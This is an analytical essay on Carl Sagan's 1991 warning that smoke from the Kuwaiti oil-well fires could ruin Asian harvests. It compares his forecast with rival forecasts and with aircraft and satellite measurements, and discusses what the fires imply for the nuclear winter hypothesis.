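# Carl Sagan's 1991 forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires and its use against predictions of catastrophe

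## What Sagan forecast in January 1991, and why

In January 1991, six days into the Gulf War, the American astronomer Carl Sagan told a national television audience that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could ruin harvests across South Asia and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Iraqi troops later set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned until November. The smoke darkened and cooled the Persian Gulf region, but the cooling did not spread more widely, and Sagan later admitted his mistake. People who distrust scientists' warnings of catastrophe have since cited the episode against such warnings, including those about AI.

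Sagan taught at Cornell University and was one of the best-known scientists in the United States. He had presented the television series *Cosmos* and won a Pulitzer Prize. He studied planetary atmospheres. Most of the numbers behind the oil-fire warning came from Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had studied the climatic effects of nuclear war with Sagan.

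### The threat and the fires

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. According to the US Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events*, Iraqi engineers began wiring wells with plastic explosive that month, and in December they rehearsed the demolition on six mock-up wells in Iraq. In *Soot clouds over Islam*, an article for the magazine New Perspectives Quarterly, Sagan and Turco (1991) cited an Iraqi announcement from autumn 1990 that Iraq was prepared to burn all 363 of Kuwait's productive wells.

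Others had warned about the fires before Sagan did. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), King Hussein of Jordan warned in November 1990 that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. By mid-January, discussion had shifted to the risk of cooling. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, printed a week before Sagan's broadcast, reported the oil industry's response. Larry Flak, a drilling engineer, thought that Kuwait would burn at most 1 to 2 million barrels a day and that the environmental consequences would not be great.

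The first widely reported fires came on 22 January. That evening, Robert MacNeil reported on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that, according to the US command, the Iraqis had blown up several wells at one site and set fire to oil tanks at three. Sources differ on the dates. The US Department of Defense dates the first burning to 16 January and the first smoke on satellite images to 8 February, whereas Sagan and Turco wrote that reconnaissance satellites had detected plumes on 22 January. On either account, few wells were burning when Sagan made his forecast, which described what would follow if Iraq carried out the rest of its threat.

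A month later Iraq set fire to the wells. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported more than 50 fires on 22 February. Two days later, as the allied ground offensive began, the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops* gave an estimate of 200. By early March, petroleum engineers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires* said that about 550 wells were burning or damaged and that 6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. The final estimates collected by the US Department of Defense range from 605 to 732 burning wells. Firefighters put out the first fires in early April and capped the last well on 6 November.

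Sagan and Turco had assumed that 363 wells would burn for months. Well over 363 burned, many of them for months, so the forecast's errors did not come from Iraq setting fewer fires than they assumed.

### Nuclear winter

The forecast grew out of research on nuclear war. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper on the smoke such a war would produce. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site AZ Quotes, they listed burning cities, forests, and oil and gas fields as sources, and estimated that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half and possibly more than a hundredfold. According to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, Turco then worked out the effect on temperatures with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, and coined the phrase "nuclear winter". Their 1983 paper in Science, *Nuclear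 winter*, is known by the authors' initials, TTAPS.

The TTAPS group adapted models built to study volcanic eruptions. For many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, they found that smoke and dust would circle the Earth within one to two weeks, average light could fall to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise". According to a research review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), the effect would last for months because the smoke would reach the stratosphere.

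The hypothesis depends on smoke reaching the stratosphere. In the troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere, rain removes smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it is dry, and smoke there can stay for months or years. The US Department of Defense (1996) likewise stated, in a question-and-answer sheet on the Kuwaiti fires, that nuclear winter requires particles to reach the stratosphere, where they remain for a long time. Zimmer (1992), writing in Discover magazine, put the necessary height at eight to ten miles (13 to 16 kilometres).

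Smoke can rise high into the atmosphere in two stages. The heat of the fire lifts it first. Then, if the smoke is dark enough, its soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Researchers call this second stage self-lofting. It made nuclear winter look worse, because smoke that keeps rising can get above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, called the duration of the effects perhaps the greatest uncertainty in the subject and cited climate simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which self-lofting occurred.

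That chapter also helps explain why a few hundred oil wells worried Sagan. He recalled a TTAPS calculation in which a war that burned only 100 city centres, using less than 1 percent of the strategic arsenals, produced a severe nuclear winter. Anyone who accepted that result had reason to take seriously the smoke from a source much smaller than a full nuclear war.

Sagan was mainly the public face of this work. He had announced nuclear winter to over 10 million readers of the Sunday supplement Parade in October 1983, two months before the Science paper appeared. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, a family friend, for the view that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to TTAPS, though he knew the research well. The public came to associate the hypothesis with him alone, and much the same happened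 with the oil fires.

### From burning wells to lost harvests

The argument about Kuwait was that burning oil would produce soot, the soot would block sunlight, and the loss of sunlight would damage crops. The result depended on every step. Sagan and Turco set out most of the argument in their article, a shorter version of which appeared in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January as *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). The article gives few numbers, so the figures have to come from what Turco and others told reporters.

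Sagan and Turco assumed that all 363 producing wells would burn and that nobody could put them out. They wrote that an expert team needs between a week and several weeks to cap one burning well, that very few such teams exist, and that none could work in a war zone. The fires would therefore burn until they died out on their own, which might take months and perhaps as long as a year. A fire that started in winter would last through the spring and summer growing season.

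Turco had told *New Scientist* that a month of oil fires could put three million tonnes of black smoke into the upper atmosphere, according to the Reuters report *Soot from Kuwaiti oil fires to hit North America in two weeks* (da Silva, 1991). Birks's estimate, reported in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991), was lower, at a million tonnes of soot in a month from fires burning 2 million barrels a day. A barrel of crude weighs roughly 0.14 tonnes, so Birks's numbers imply that about 12 percent of the burned oil, by mass, would turn into soot. Everything later in the argument scales with this percentage, called the emission factor, which was open to dispute at the time. *Will sabotage cancel springtime*, a magazine article from the early weeks of the war, quotes the physicist Richard Small, who had studied the question for the Pentagon and expected 15,000 tons of smoke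 a day from the wells. Turco's estimate is equivalent to about 100,000 tonnes a day.

The oil-fire forecast differed from nuclear winter in how high the smoke would rise, a difference that later retellings often miss. According to Zimmer, Turco calculated that self-lofting would carry a significant amount of smoke into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. Sagan and Turco wrote that there were "plausible circumstances" in which the soot would rise many kilometres, and that experimental fires had demonstrated self-lofting. But they also wrote that the smoke would not rise as high as a great volcanic cloud and would stay too low to harm the ozone layer.

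Smoke in the troposphere washes out, so it may seem odd that they expected it to matter. The answer lies in the supply. A nuclear war would inject its smoke more or less at once, and a long winter would require that smoke to stay up. Oil wells keep burning. Sagan and Turco argued that soot would enter the air at one rate and leave it at another until the two balanced, and the amount aloft would then hold steady for as long as the fires lasted. As a formula:

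smoke aloft = smoke added per day × average residence time in days

The magazine article quotes a figure from Turco of 1.5 million tons of smoke in circulation after 12 to 25 weeks of burning. Combined with the 100,000 tonnes a day above, this implies a residence time of about two weeks. The estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different press reports and Turco may have had different cases in mind. The forecast needed smoke to stay aloft for something like weeks, though not months. A residence time of a few days would have cut the amount aloft several times over. Zimmer writes that Turco and his colleagues also had an assumption from the nuclear work that oily soot would repel water, which led them to think that 75 to 90 percent of the smoke from a nuclear war would escape the rain.

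The forecasts of how much area the smoke would cover are harder to interpret. Sagan and Turco thought the soot "might well stretch over all of South Asia" and might cover perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. The upper figure matches Turco's statement to New Scientist that the smoke could obscure up to a fifth of the world's skies, which is 40 percent of one hemisphere. But *Will sabotage cancel springtime* calculates the effects of a soot cloud half the size of the continental United States, which is under 2 percent of the hemisphere. Sunlight beneath that cloud would fall by 20 percent and average temperatures by 4 °F, or about 2 °C. Turco also told Zimmer that the layer over the hemisphere as a whole would be so thin that "you wouldn't ever notice it in the sky". These figures probably refer to smoke of different thickness, but a reader of the article in January 1991 could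 not have known that and would have pictured dark smoke over a third of the hemisphere.

Sagan and Turco illustrated the cooling with the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. The following year became known in New England and Europe as the year without a summer. Crops failed from Newfoundland to the Caribbean, food riots broke out in England and France, and Ireland and Italy had famine. Sagan and Turco acknowledged that Tambora had thrown a very large mass of fine, transparent particles into the stratosphere, while the wells would send up a much smaller mass of much darker particles, and not as high. They claimed that these differences would roughly cancel, so that about as much sunlight would get through either cloud. This comparison covers how dark it would be under the smoke, but not how far the smoke would spread or how long it would last. Tambora's cloud, high above the rain,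 could spread much farther and last much longer.

The last steps of the forecast concerned food. Zimmer describes the monsoon as Sagan's main concern. Every summer the Tibetan plateau heats up, the air above it rises, and moist ocean air flows in to replace it, bringing rain to the farmland between India and Thailand. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the air might not rise, and the rains that feed hundreds of millions of people might fail. Frost was a separate danger. Sagan and Turco wrote that a single night below freezing is enough to destroy the Asian rice crop, and that a drop of 3 or 4 °C can destroy the grain crop of Canada and the American Midwest. Sagan's 1986 chapter gave a similar threshold for Canadian wheat and barley, which survive a cooling of two or three degrees with little harm but fail altogether with one more degree. With thresholds like these, a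 modest cooling is enough to cause a disaster, and a small error in the predicted temperature can change whether a disaster is forecast.

### On television and in print

Sagan appeared on ABC's late-evening news programme Nightline on 22 January, the day of the first reported fires, opposite the physicist Fred Singer, who expected far milder effects. Sagan spoke for about two minutes. Zimmer quotes him as saying, "We think the net effects will be very similar" to those of Tambora, and Sagan then mentioned the failed harvests and starvation of 1816. He said such an outcome "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia in particular and might extend to a good part of the Northern Hemisphere.

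The printed article makes similar claims with more qualifications. It says the soot could travel around the world "in some circumstances" and compares the fires "at their worst" with Tambora. Near the end of the newspaper version, Sagan and Turco say they cannot be certain of this much cooling and darkening. They warn people anyway because they consider the danger to the food of hundreds of millions, at least in South Asia, "likely enough that it should affect the war plans of the nations involved". They add that military planners prepare even for remote contingencies if the consequences are grave. They ask Iraq to reconsider burning the wells and the coalition to avoid bombing large numbers of oil and gas installations.

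Sagan had been making this argument for years. In 1986 he compared nuclear winter to Russian roulette with an unknown number of loaded chambers, and asked whether the player's uncertainty about the number should make any difference. He complained that officials planned for the worst the Soviet Union could do but assumed the best about the climate. So the 1991 article is best read as a warning about a risk, with a rough judgment that the risk was substantial. It gives no probability, so it is hard to say afterwards how wrong it was.

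Neither version of the article contains the phrase "nuclear winter", although a forecast of one is among several stronger claims attributed to Sagan. Roylance, who interviewed Sagan for the Baltimore Evening Sun, reported that the disruption would be far less serious than in the nuclear-winter scenarios, and that some scientists were calling it a "Saddam autumn". Kuwait's fires would produce less than 1 percent of the smoke of a full nuclear war, and Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter "were irrelevant". Newspapers nevertheless framed the forecast as one of nuclear winter almost at once. The day after the broadcast, the Christian Science Monitor ran *Oil fires not a big threat, some say* (Hey, 1991), with a headline about scientists disputing a forecast of a "nuclear-winter effect". *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires* (Johnston, 1991), a letter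 to a Texas newspaper, attacked Sagan on the same assumption. The Dallas Morning News later wrote that Sagan had expected the smoke to demonstrate the nuclear-winter theory.

Sagan relied on nuclear-winter science to forecast something smaller than a nuclear winter. Turco had scaled down his nuclear-winter estimates of smoke production and self-lofting to fit the oil fields. Sagan seems to have mentioned the connection on the air. *Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (2010), a web account of the broadcast, paraphrases him as saying that the nuclear-winter research showed the smoke would rise into the upper atmosphere. The writer is unknown, so the paraphrase deserves limited weight, but it fits with the other evidence.

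It was Birks who predicted "sub-freezing" temperatures. He told Roylance that significant effects on climate would require 300 to 500 burning wells, and that the clouds would be patchy, with freezing weather where they lingered for several days. In *Will sabotage cancel springtime*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider suggested that if the fires were still burning in spring, the stronger sunlight might lift smoke into the stratosphere.

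Turco blamed television for much of the confusion. In a sound-bite environment, he told Zimmer, "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". He has a point about the conditions. In late February he told the Los Angeles Times to expect little effect if crews put the fires out within weeks, and darkness, cold and doubtful harvests in the region if the smoke persisted for months. Nothing so explicit survives from Nightline. But the complaint explains only part of the trouble. In print, with as much room as they needed, Sagan and Turco still judged a threat to South Asia's food supply likely enough to change the conduct of a war, and they chose Tambora as the example. Television coverage dropped the conditions, but the forecast of what would happen if hundreds of wells burned for months was their own.

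## The forecasts compared with the measurements

Scientists had been arguing publicly about the fires since the first days of January. Whether modellers as a group got them wrong depends on when each of them made a forecast. The US Department of Defense dates the peak of the burning to 22 to 24 February, and only those who published after that could look at satellite pictures of the smoke first.

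### Before the mass ignition

On 2 January about 30 scientists and engineers met in London to discuss what a Gulf war might do to the environment. John Cox, a chemical engineer, told them that almost 3 million barrels of oil a day could burn and that the annual rains in Asia might fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Warn of Global Fallout From Warfare* (1991), he also expected temperatures in the Gulf to fall by up to 68 °F. This is probably a conversion error, because a temperature of 20 °C is 68 °F, but a fall of 20 °C is only a fall of 36 °F.

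Paul Crutzen, co-author of the 1982 paper on smoke from nuclear war, made the most extreme calculation. He used an estimate from Abdullah Toukan, science adviser to King Hussein of Jordan, that as much as 10 million barrels a day could burn if Iraq also lit wells that were out of commission. Crutzen said he could not vouch for that figure. He calculated that soot would cover half of the Northern Hemisphere within 100 days and that temperatures beneath it could fall by 5 to 10 °C in the short term. Nature's *Oil-well climate catastrophe?* (1991) reported the result on 10 January, twelve days before Sagan appeared on Nightline. It also reported the result's main weakness, which was the central issue in the dispute. The soot had to reach the stratosphere to have more than a regional effect, and some climate scientists doubted that burning wells could lift it there.

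The same article quoted John Houghton, director of the British Meteorological Office, as saying, "We don't think there's a major climate problem". His director of research, Keith Browning, had no time to run detailed simulations and was preparing a "common-sense assessment" that assumed 2 million barrels a day. However, *Will sabotage cancel springtime* quotes the Met Office's conclusion that cooling "could locally reduce rainfall" during the Asian summer monsoon.

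John Birks, Crutzen's co-author in 1982, gave his forecast on 22 January, the day of the Nightline broadcast. He told Roylance that if hundreds of wells burned out of control for several months, the environmental consequences would begin to show in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan and India.

Fred Singer, Sagan's opponent on Nightline, expected almost none of the effects Sagan forecast. According to *Kuwaiti Oil Fires*, an anonymous web account of the broadcast, he said the smoke would rise to about 3,000 feet (910 metres) and rain out after three to five days.

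A day later the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reached a similar view in an assessment for the government's oil-spill response team, which the US Department of Defense later released. NOAA's scientists wrote that over dry land a natural lid at 3,000 to 5,000 feet tends to trap smoke near the ground, where particles stay for a few days or perhaps a week. A large enough fire or a storm could push the plume through the lid. The smoke might then drift for weeks and remain visible for a thousand miles, though very diluted. The scientists saw no way for it to reach the stratosphere at Middle Eastern latitudes, and they ruled out widespread cooling. Singer's 3,000 feet is the bottom of NOAA's range, so he probably meant the same lid.

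Richard Small, the physicist who had studied the question for the Pentagon, also expected the smoke to stay low. In *Will sabotage cancel springtime* he puts the plumes from the wells no higher than one kilometre. Burning refineries would add 90,000 tons of smoke, some of it rising as high as three kilometres. He compared the outcome to the Yellowstone forest fires of 1988, with perhaps 5 percent less sunlight and slight cooling in the region. According to the Los Angeles Times, his firm's January report warned of unprecedented pollution but dismissed a change in climate.

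Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California ran computer models and agreed with the Met Office that the effect on global temperatures would probably be small, though the loss of sunlight might cool the ground considerably near the fires. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* (1991) reports that their leader, Michael MacCracken, predicted in *Science* that the worst plausible fires would produce pollution about as severe as on a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Australia's national research organisation, CSIRO, forecast that soot would spread through most of the Northern Hemisphere within 14 days, but its scientists told da Silva that they doubted it would change the climate.

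Modellers as a group therefore did not fail. Before the wells burned, the Met Office, Livermore, NOAA, Small and Singer all expected the serious effects to stay in the region. The frightening forecasts came mainly from Crutzen, Birks, Turco and Sagan, who had all helped write the original nuclear-winter papers. When Iraq lit the wells in late February, the atmospheric chemist Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the scientific consensus was against worldwide effects.

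### After the mass ignition

Crutzen kept to his conditional forecast into the spring. In early April, Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that the wells might emit about 30 million tons of smoke in a year. It also reported Crutzen's estimate that the hemisphere would cool by 2 °C if only 1 percent of that smoke reached the stratosphere.

The two studies most often cited as correct forecasts came out in *Nature* in May, when the wells had been burning for nearly three months. In *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, Browning, Allam, Ballard and colleagues (1991) at the Met Office used satellite observations to constrain their model. They expected most of the smoke to stay in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, daytime temperatures to drop by about 10 °C within about 200 kilometres of the fires, and acid rain and smog to occur occasionally within 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres.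 They thought any change in the Asian monsoon was unlikely to exceed its normal year-to-year variation. In *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, a German group, Bakan, Chlond and colleagues (1991), simulated the global climate and found that temperature changes outside the Gulf region were small and statistically insignificant.

These papers deserve less credit as predictions than the statements from January, because their authors already knew roughly how the smoke was behaving. But the Met Office's conclusion in May was close to what Houghton had said on 10 January, so the satellite pictures do not explain why that conclusion was right.

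### What the aircraft and satellites found

The Met Office flew a C-130 aircraft through the smoke in March, and NOAA lists several reports from those flights. Two American research aircraft, from the University of Washington and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, made the fullest measurements between 16 May and 12 June. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, *Science*, 1992) summarised the results.

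Researchers calculated from the carbon in the plume that 4.6 million barrels of oil a day were burning, give or take 1.2 million. The fires gave off about 12,000 tonnes of particles a day, of which about 3,400 tonnes were soot. South of Kuwait City, the smoke from the separate fields merged into a single plume about 40 kilometres wide. About 100 kilometres from the fires, the thickest parts of the plume let through about 10 percent of the sun's radiation and absorbed 75 to 80 percent. On their flights, the researchers never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled for two days and 1,600 kilometres. It therefore stayed below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometres over the region.

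It was dark and cold under the smoke. Zimmer reports temperatures in Kuwait as much as 20 °F (11 °C) below normal, close to the Met Office's figure. An eyewitness quoted in ADST's *Towering Infernos* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, remembered temperatures in March in the 50s Fahrenheit in Kuwait City and in the 90s in Riyadh. Ordinary weather may explain part of that difference. Hobbs and Radke report that May temperatures in Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from Kuwait, averaged about 4 °C below normal, making it the coldest May there in 35 years.

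Farther away, the effects were hard to find. Traces of smoke may have reached Hawaii and Wyoming, which would support CSIRO's forecast of its spread, but Hobbs and Radke judged the amounts too small to matter for the climate. Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014) reexamined data from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite and found that the smoke had sometimes crossed the Sahara and reached the North Atlantic. According to Down To Earth's *Oilwell fires*, the World Meteorological Organization concluded that the fires did no global or lasting damage to the atmosphere.

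The smoke may have affected the weather in South Asia, where Sagan had expected famine, but the evidence comes from a simulation. Thomas Sullivan, a meteorologist at Livermore, later fed actual weather readings into a model and found simulated smoke over parts of India that had had heavy rain, and over Bangladesh at the time of the April cyclone that killed 140,000 people. Sullivan told Zimmer that the possibility of a link "bears more investigation". He suggested that the smoke might have made rain fall early in some places, leaving less for regions farther north. Such an effect on the monsoon would differ from the failure that Sagan feared.

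### Where the forecast broke down

Iraq lit more wells than Sagan had assumed, so a smaller fire cannot explain the forecast's error. Hobbs and Radke give four reasons why the global effects were probably insignificant: the fires made less soot than expected, and the smoke was paler, stayed low, and did not last. Each reason corresponds to a step in Sagan and Turco's argument.

The fires produced less soot than forecast, so the estimate of how much smoke would enter the air was too high. Crude oil burned cleanly at the damaged wellheads. *Chemical composition of emissions from the Kuwait oil fires* (Ferek, Hobbs and colleagues, 1992) reports that about 96 percent of the carbon in the fuel was emitted as carbon dioxide. The mass of the smoke was 2 percent of the mass of the fuel, and a fifth of the smoke was soot, which gives a soot emission factor of 0.4 percent. *Kuwaiti oil fires: Composition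 of source smoke* (1992), by a separate team that sampled smoke near the ground, also calls the combustion "surprisingly efficient".

Sagan and Turco's forecast depended on dark smoke absorbing sunlight and rising as a result. Researchers measure darkness by the single-scattering albedo, the share of the light a particle intercepts that it scatters instead of absorbing. *Optical extinction of smoke from the Kuwait oil fires* (1992) reports an albedo of 0.35 to 0.4 for black plumes, 0.85 to 0.95 for white ones and 0.52 to 0.6 for the merged plume. The white smoke came from about a quarter of the fires, where salty water came up with the oil and the salt scattered the light. Smoke from burning jet fuel, studied earlier, had an albedo of 0.32. A particle of the merged plume therefore absorbed roughly 40 to 48 percent of the light it intercepted, compared with 68 percent for jet-fuel smoke. This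 difference is much smaller than the error in the amount of soot, and the two are not independent, because smoke with less soot in it is paler.

The smoke was dark enough for sunlight to heat it. Herring (1994), in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, calculated that sunlight warmed parts of the plume at rates of up to 90 °C a day. This heating made the smoke rise, but the warm layer was too wide to rise quickly as a whole, and winds and turbulence dispersed it before it could reach the upper troposphere. Hobbs and Radke add that the fires were not intense enough to break through the layers of stable air over the region.

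The low height also affected where the smoke went. Sagan and Turco had written in the Los Angeles Times that the higher the smoke rose, the farther east it would travel, over Iran and Pakistan towards India and China. Winds in the lowest kilometre or so over the Gulf blow mostly from the north and north-west, and they turn more westerly higher up. The US Department of Defense reports that the plumes generally rose to 10,000 to 12,000 feet (3 to 3.7 kilometres) and the weather tended to carry them south-east, down the Gulf.

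The last assumption to fail was that soot would build up in the air faster than rain could remove it. Turco's group had expected oily soot to repel water, but salt and sulphate in the Kuwaiti smoke made many of its particles good seeds for cloud droplets. Randy Cofer of NASA explained to Zimmer that even if a particle is 99 percent one compound, the other 1 percent determines how the particle behaves in water if that 1 percent is on the surface. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the smoke stayed in the air for a matter of days on average.

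Sagan was right that thick smoke would darken the sky and cool the ground, and both effects were about as large as he had feared or larger. His claims about frost and rice remained untested because no thick smoke reached the fields.

### How far off the soot estimates were

Sagan published no figures for soot, but Birks gave enough for a comparison. He expected that after a month, when the fires had given off a million tonnes of soot, rain would remove old soot as fast as the fires added new soot. If roughly a million tonnes were in the air then, the average particle would have stayed up for about 30 days. This assumption is generous to the forecast's arithmetic, since some soot would have washed out during the month.

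Birks's numbers imply an emission factor of about 12 percent, while the measurements imply about 0.5 percent. The measured 4.6 million barrels of oil a day weigh about 630,000 tonnes, at 7.3 barrels to the tonne, and the measured emissions were 3,400 tonnes a day. The measured residence time is given only as "days", and five days is a reasonable value for it.

| | Birks's forecast | Measured | Forecast divided by measured |
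|---|---|---|---|
| Oil burned per day | 2 million barrels | 4.6 million barrels | 0.4 |
| Soot as a share of the oil's mass | 12% | 0.5% | 23 |
| Soot per day | 33,000 tonnes | 3,400 tonnes | 10 |
| Residence time | 30 days | about 5 days | 6 |
| Soot in the air | 1 million tonnes | 17,000 tonnes | 60 |

Birks overestimated the soot in the air by a factor of about 60, even though he underestimated the size of the fire by more than half. Most of the error came from the emission factor.

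The result is rough. The gap would be a factor of nearly 100 with a residence time of three days, and about 30 with ten days. The American flights also came after crews had put out about a fifth of the fires. Measurements from the British flights in March had led to an estimate of 17,500 tonnes of soot a day, but Hobbs and Radke point out that the British team measured all the particles and counted them as soot. If soot made up the same share of the smoke in March as in May, the true figure was about 5,000 tonnes a day, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 40.

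Small's forecast was much more accurate. He predicted 15,000 tons of smoke a day, counting all particles, which is close to the 12,000 tonnes that the aircraft measured. The match makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because more wells burned than he had assumed.

### Scoring the other side

The smoke generally rose three or four times as high as the 3,000 feet Singer predicted, and some of it reached 20,000 feet. He was nearly right about how long it would stay in the air, and right that this would limit how far it spread. The smoke's lifetime mattered more than its height, because the amount of smoke in the air depends directly on how long it stays there. The measurements clearly support his position on the main question of the debate, whether the smoke would threaten harvests across Asia.

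Several of the reassuring forecasts understated what happened near the fires. NOAA's assessment, released by the US Department of Defense, predicted a minor and temporary loss of sunlight, and only within the first few miles. The thickest smoke blocked about nine-tenths of the sunlight 100 kilometres away. MacCracken's comparison with Los Angeles airport is hard to reconcile with that plume, unless he meant the smoke much farther downwind. Larry Flak, a drilling engineer, expected 1 to 2 million barrels a day to burn, which was too low by a factor of at least two. The air in Kuwait was also dangerous. Zimmer reports that public health experts at a Harvard conference in August expected it to kill 1,000 Kuwaitis over the following year. He rightly concluded that everyone had been wrong in some way, but the errors differed greatly in size. The optimists underestimated how bad conditions would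 be around the Gulf, while Sagan warned of hunger among hundreds of millions of people in places that the thick smoke never reached.

### Sagan's admission

Sagan acknowledged the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1996), where he suggested that scientists should occasionally list their mistakes and gave five of his own. Four concerned Venus, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. The fifth was his warning that so much smoke from Kuwait might rise so high that it would disrupt farming in much of South Asia. He wrote that it was pitch black at noon over the Persian Gulf and temperatures there fell by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia was spared.

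Sagan's summary makes the forecast look better than the record does. He leaves out the possible spread over 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere and changes "seems to be in the cards" to "might". He also suggests that the warning failed because the smoke did not reach the stratosphere, but in January 1991 he and Turco had expected great harm from smoke at lower altitudes.

People who quote the passage often omit its last sentence: "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations." Sagan then excused his four planetary mistakes, but not his Kuwait forecast, on the grounds that he had been trying to understand distant worlds from a few clues before spacecraft had examined them thoroughly.

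## What the fires show about nuclear winter

Sagan and Turco based their forecast on research into nuclear winter, so its failure raised doubts about that research. If soot from burning oil did not rise and spread as they expected, soot from burning cities might not either. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a few hundred oil wells are a poor model of a nuclear war.

### The critics' case

Fred Singer, Sagan's opponent on Nightline, made the argument in a later article for the Independent Institute, an American think tank. He recalled that the Kuwaiti smoke rained out after a few days, and he called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science". He thought the TTAPS group had contrived their result, because it depended on smoke of just the right thickness covering the whole Earth for many months.

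The blogger "bean" published a more detailed critique, *Nuclear winter* (2022), on Naval Gazing. He notes that Turco, Brian Toon or the climatologist Alan Robock had a hand in most of the research, and that the few papers he found by others tend to predict milder effects. He also complains that nobody has tested the models properly. Modellers usually point to simulations of volcanic eruptions, whose particles differ greatly from soot. Robock looked for cooling from the cities that burned in the Second World War and found no significant drop in temperature. In a later online discussion, bean said that after so many false alarms, above all Sagan's about Kuwait, he would not trust the models until someone had validated them on real events.

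The record on Kuwait helps to decide whether the physics is right, unlike Singer's complaint about politics. In 1991 scientists who had developed the nuclear-winter hypothesis overestimated how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise and how long it would last. All three errors exaggerated the cooling, and the same three quantities determine how severe a nuclear winter would be. This alone is good reason to trust the hypothesis less, unless city fires differ from oil fires in relevant ways.

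### How much smoke

Turco replied that Kuwait's fires would produce less than 1 percent of the smoke of a full nuclear war. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) puts the smoke in the main TTAPS case at 225 million tonnes. At the 12,000 tonnes of particles a day that the American aircraft measured, the wells would have emitted about 3 million tonnes before crews capped the last one. That is 1.4 percent of the TTAPS figure, and the true share was probably lower because the number of burning wells kept falling, so Turco was roughly right.

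The Naval Gazing essay puts the soot alone at about 8 million tonnes and treats the lack of a climate effect as strong evidence against the nuclear winter models. At the measured rate of 3,400 tonnes a day, the fires emitted less than 0.9 million tonnes of soot in total, so the essay overstates the size of the test about ninefold.

But Turco's point holds only for a large war. In 2007 Robock, Toon and Turco argued that a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot and change the climate more than anything in human history. The Kuwaiti fires produced about a sixth as much soot, with no significant effect on the world's climate. To defend the newer claim, they have to show that smoke from burning cities would rise much higher than the smoke in Kuwait did.

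### How high it would rise

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimate that the Hiroshima fire released far more heat per square metre than the Kuwaiti oil fires. They put the power of a burning well at 300 megawatts. The wells stood about a kilometre apart, so the average over the oil field was 0.3 kilowatts per square metre. Their estimate for Hiroshima is 170 kilowatts per square metre. There, 13 square kilometres burned within hours in a firestorm, a fire that burns over a large area at once and draws air inward.

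The Kuwaiti fires differed from the Hiroshima fire more in how concentrated their heat was than in how much they released. A barrel of crude holds about 6 gigajoules, so burning 4.6 million barrels a day released roughly as much energy each day as the whole Hiroshima fire, but from hundreds of separate points.

Defenders often support this argument with a rule about plumes. A plume draws in cool air as it rises, so much of any extra heat goes into warming that air instead of lifting the smoke further. In still air of a given stability, this leads to:

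plume height ∝ (power of the fire)^¼

Individual wells in Kuwait burned at between 90 megawatts and 2 gigawatts. A firestorm might have 1,000 times the power of the largest well fire. Since the height smoke reaches scales with the fourth root of a fire's power, the firestorm's smoke should rise about 5.6 times as high.

Whether that is high enough to reach the stratosphere depends on the height assumed for the oil-well plumes. Richard Small had expected them to rise no more than a kilometre, which would put the firestorm's smoke below 6 kilometres, still in the troposphere. The Kuwaiti smoke generally rose to 3 to 3.7 kilometres, which would give 17 to 21 kilometres, well into the stratosphere. But by then the plumes had merged and sunlight had warmed them, so their height does not show how far a single well's fire would lift its smoke, and the rule cannot be used to determine whether the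 firestorm's smoke would reach the stratosphere.

The classic formula for plume height also breaks down in the conditions that matter most. *The Ceiling Height of Wildland Fire Plumes in Sheared Boundary Layer Flow* (2025) notes that the formula assumes a point source and no crosswind, and adds a correction for wind, which bends plumes towards the ground. A city fire is also too wide to treat as a point. A wide plume mixes less with the surrounding air, so it stays hot for longer. Toon and colleagues expect fires more than about 10 kilometres across to send smoke deep into the stratosphere. They expect smoke from a Hiroshima-sized fire, which is 4 kilometres across, to stop in the upper troposphere, and sunlight would then have to lift it into the stratosphere.

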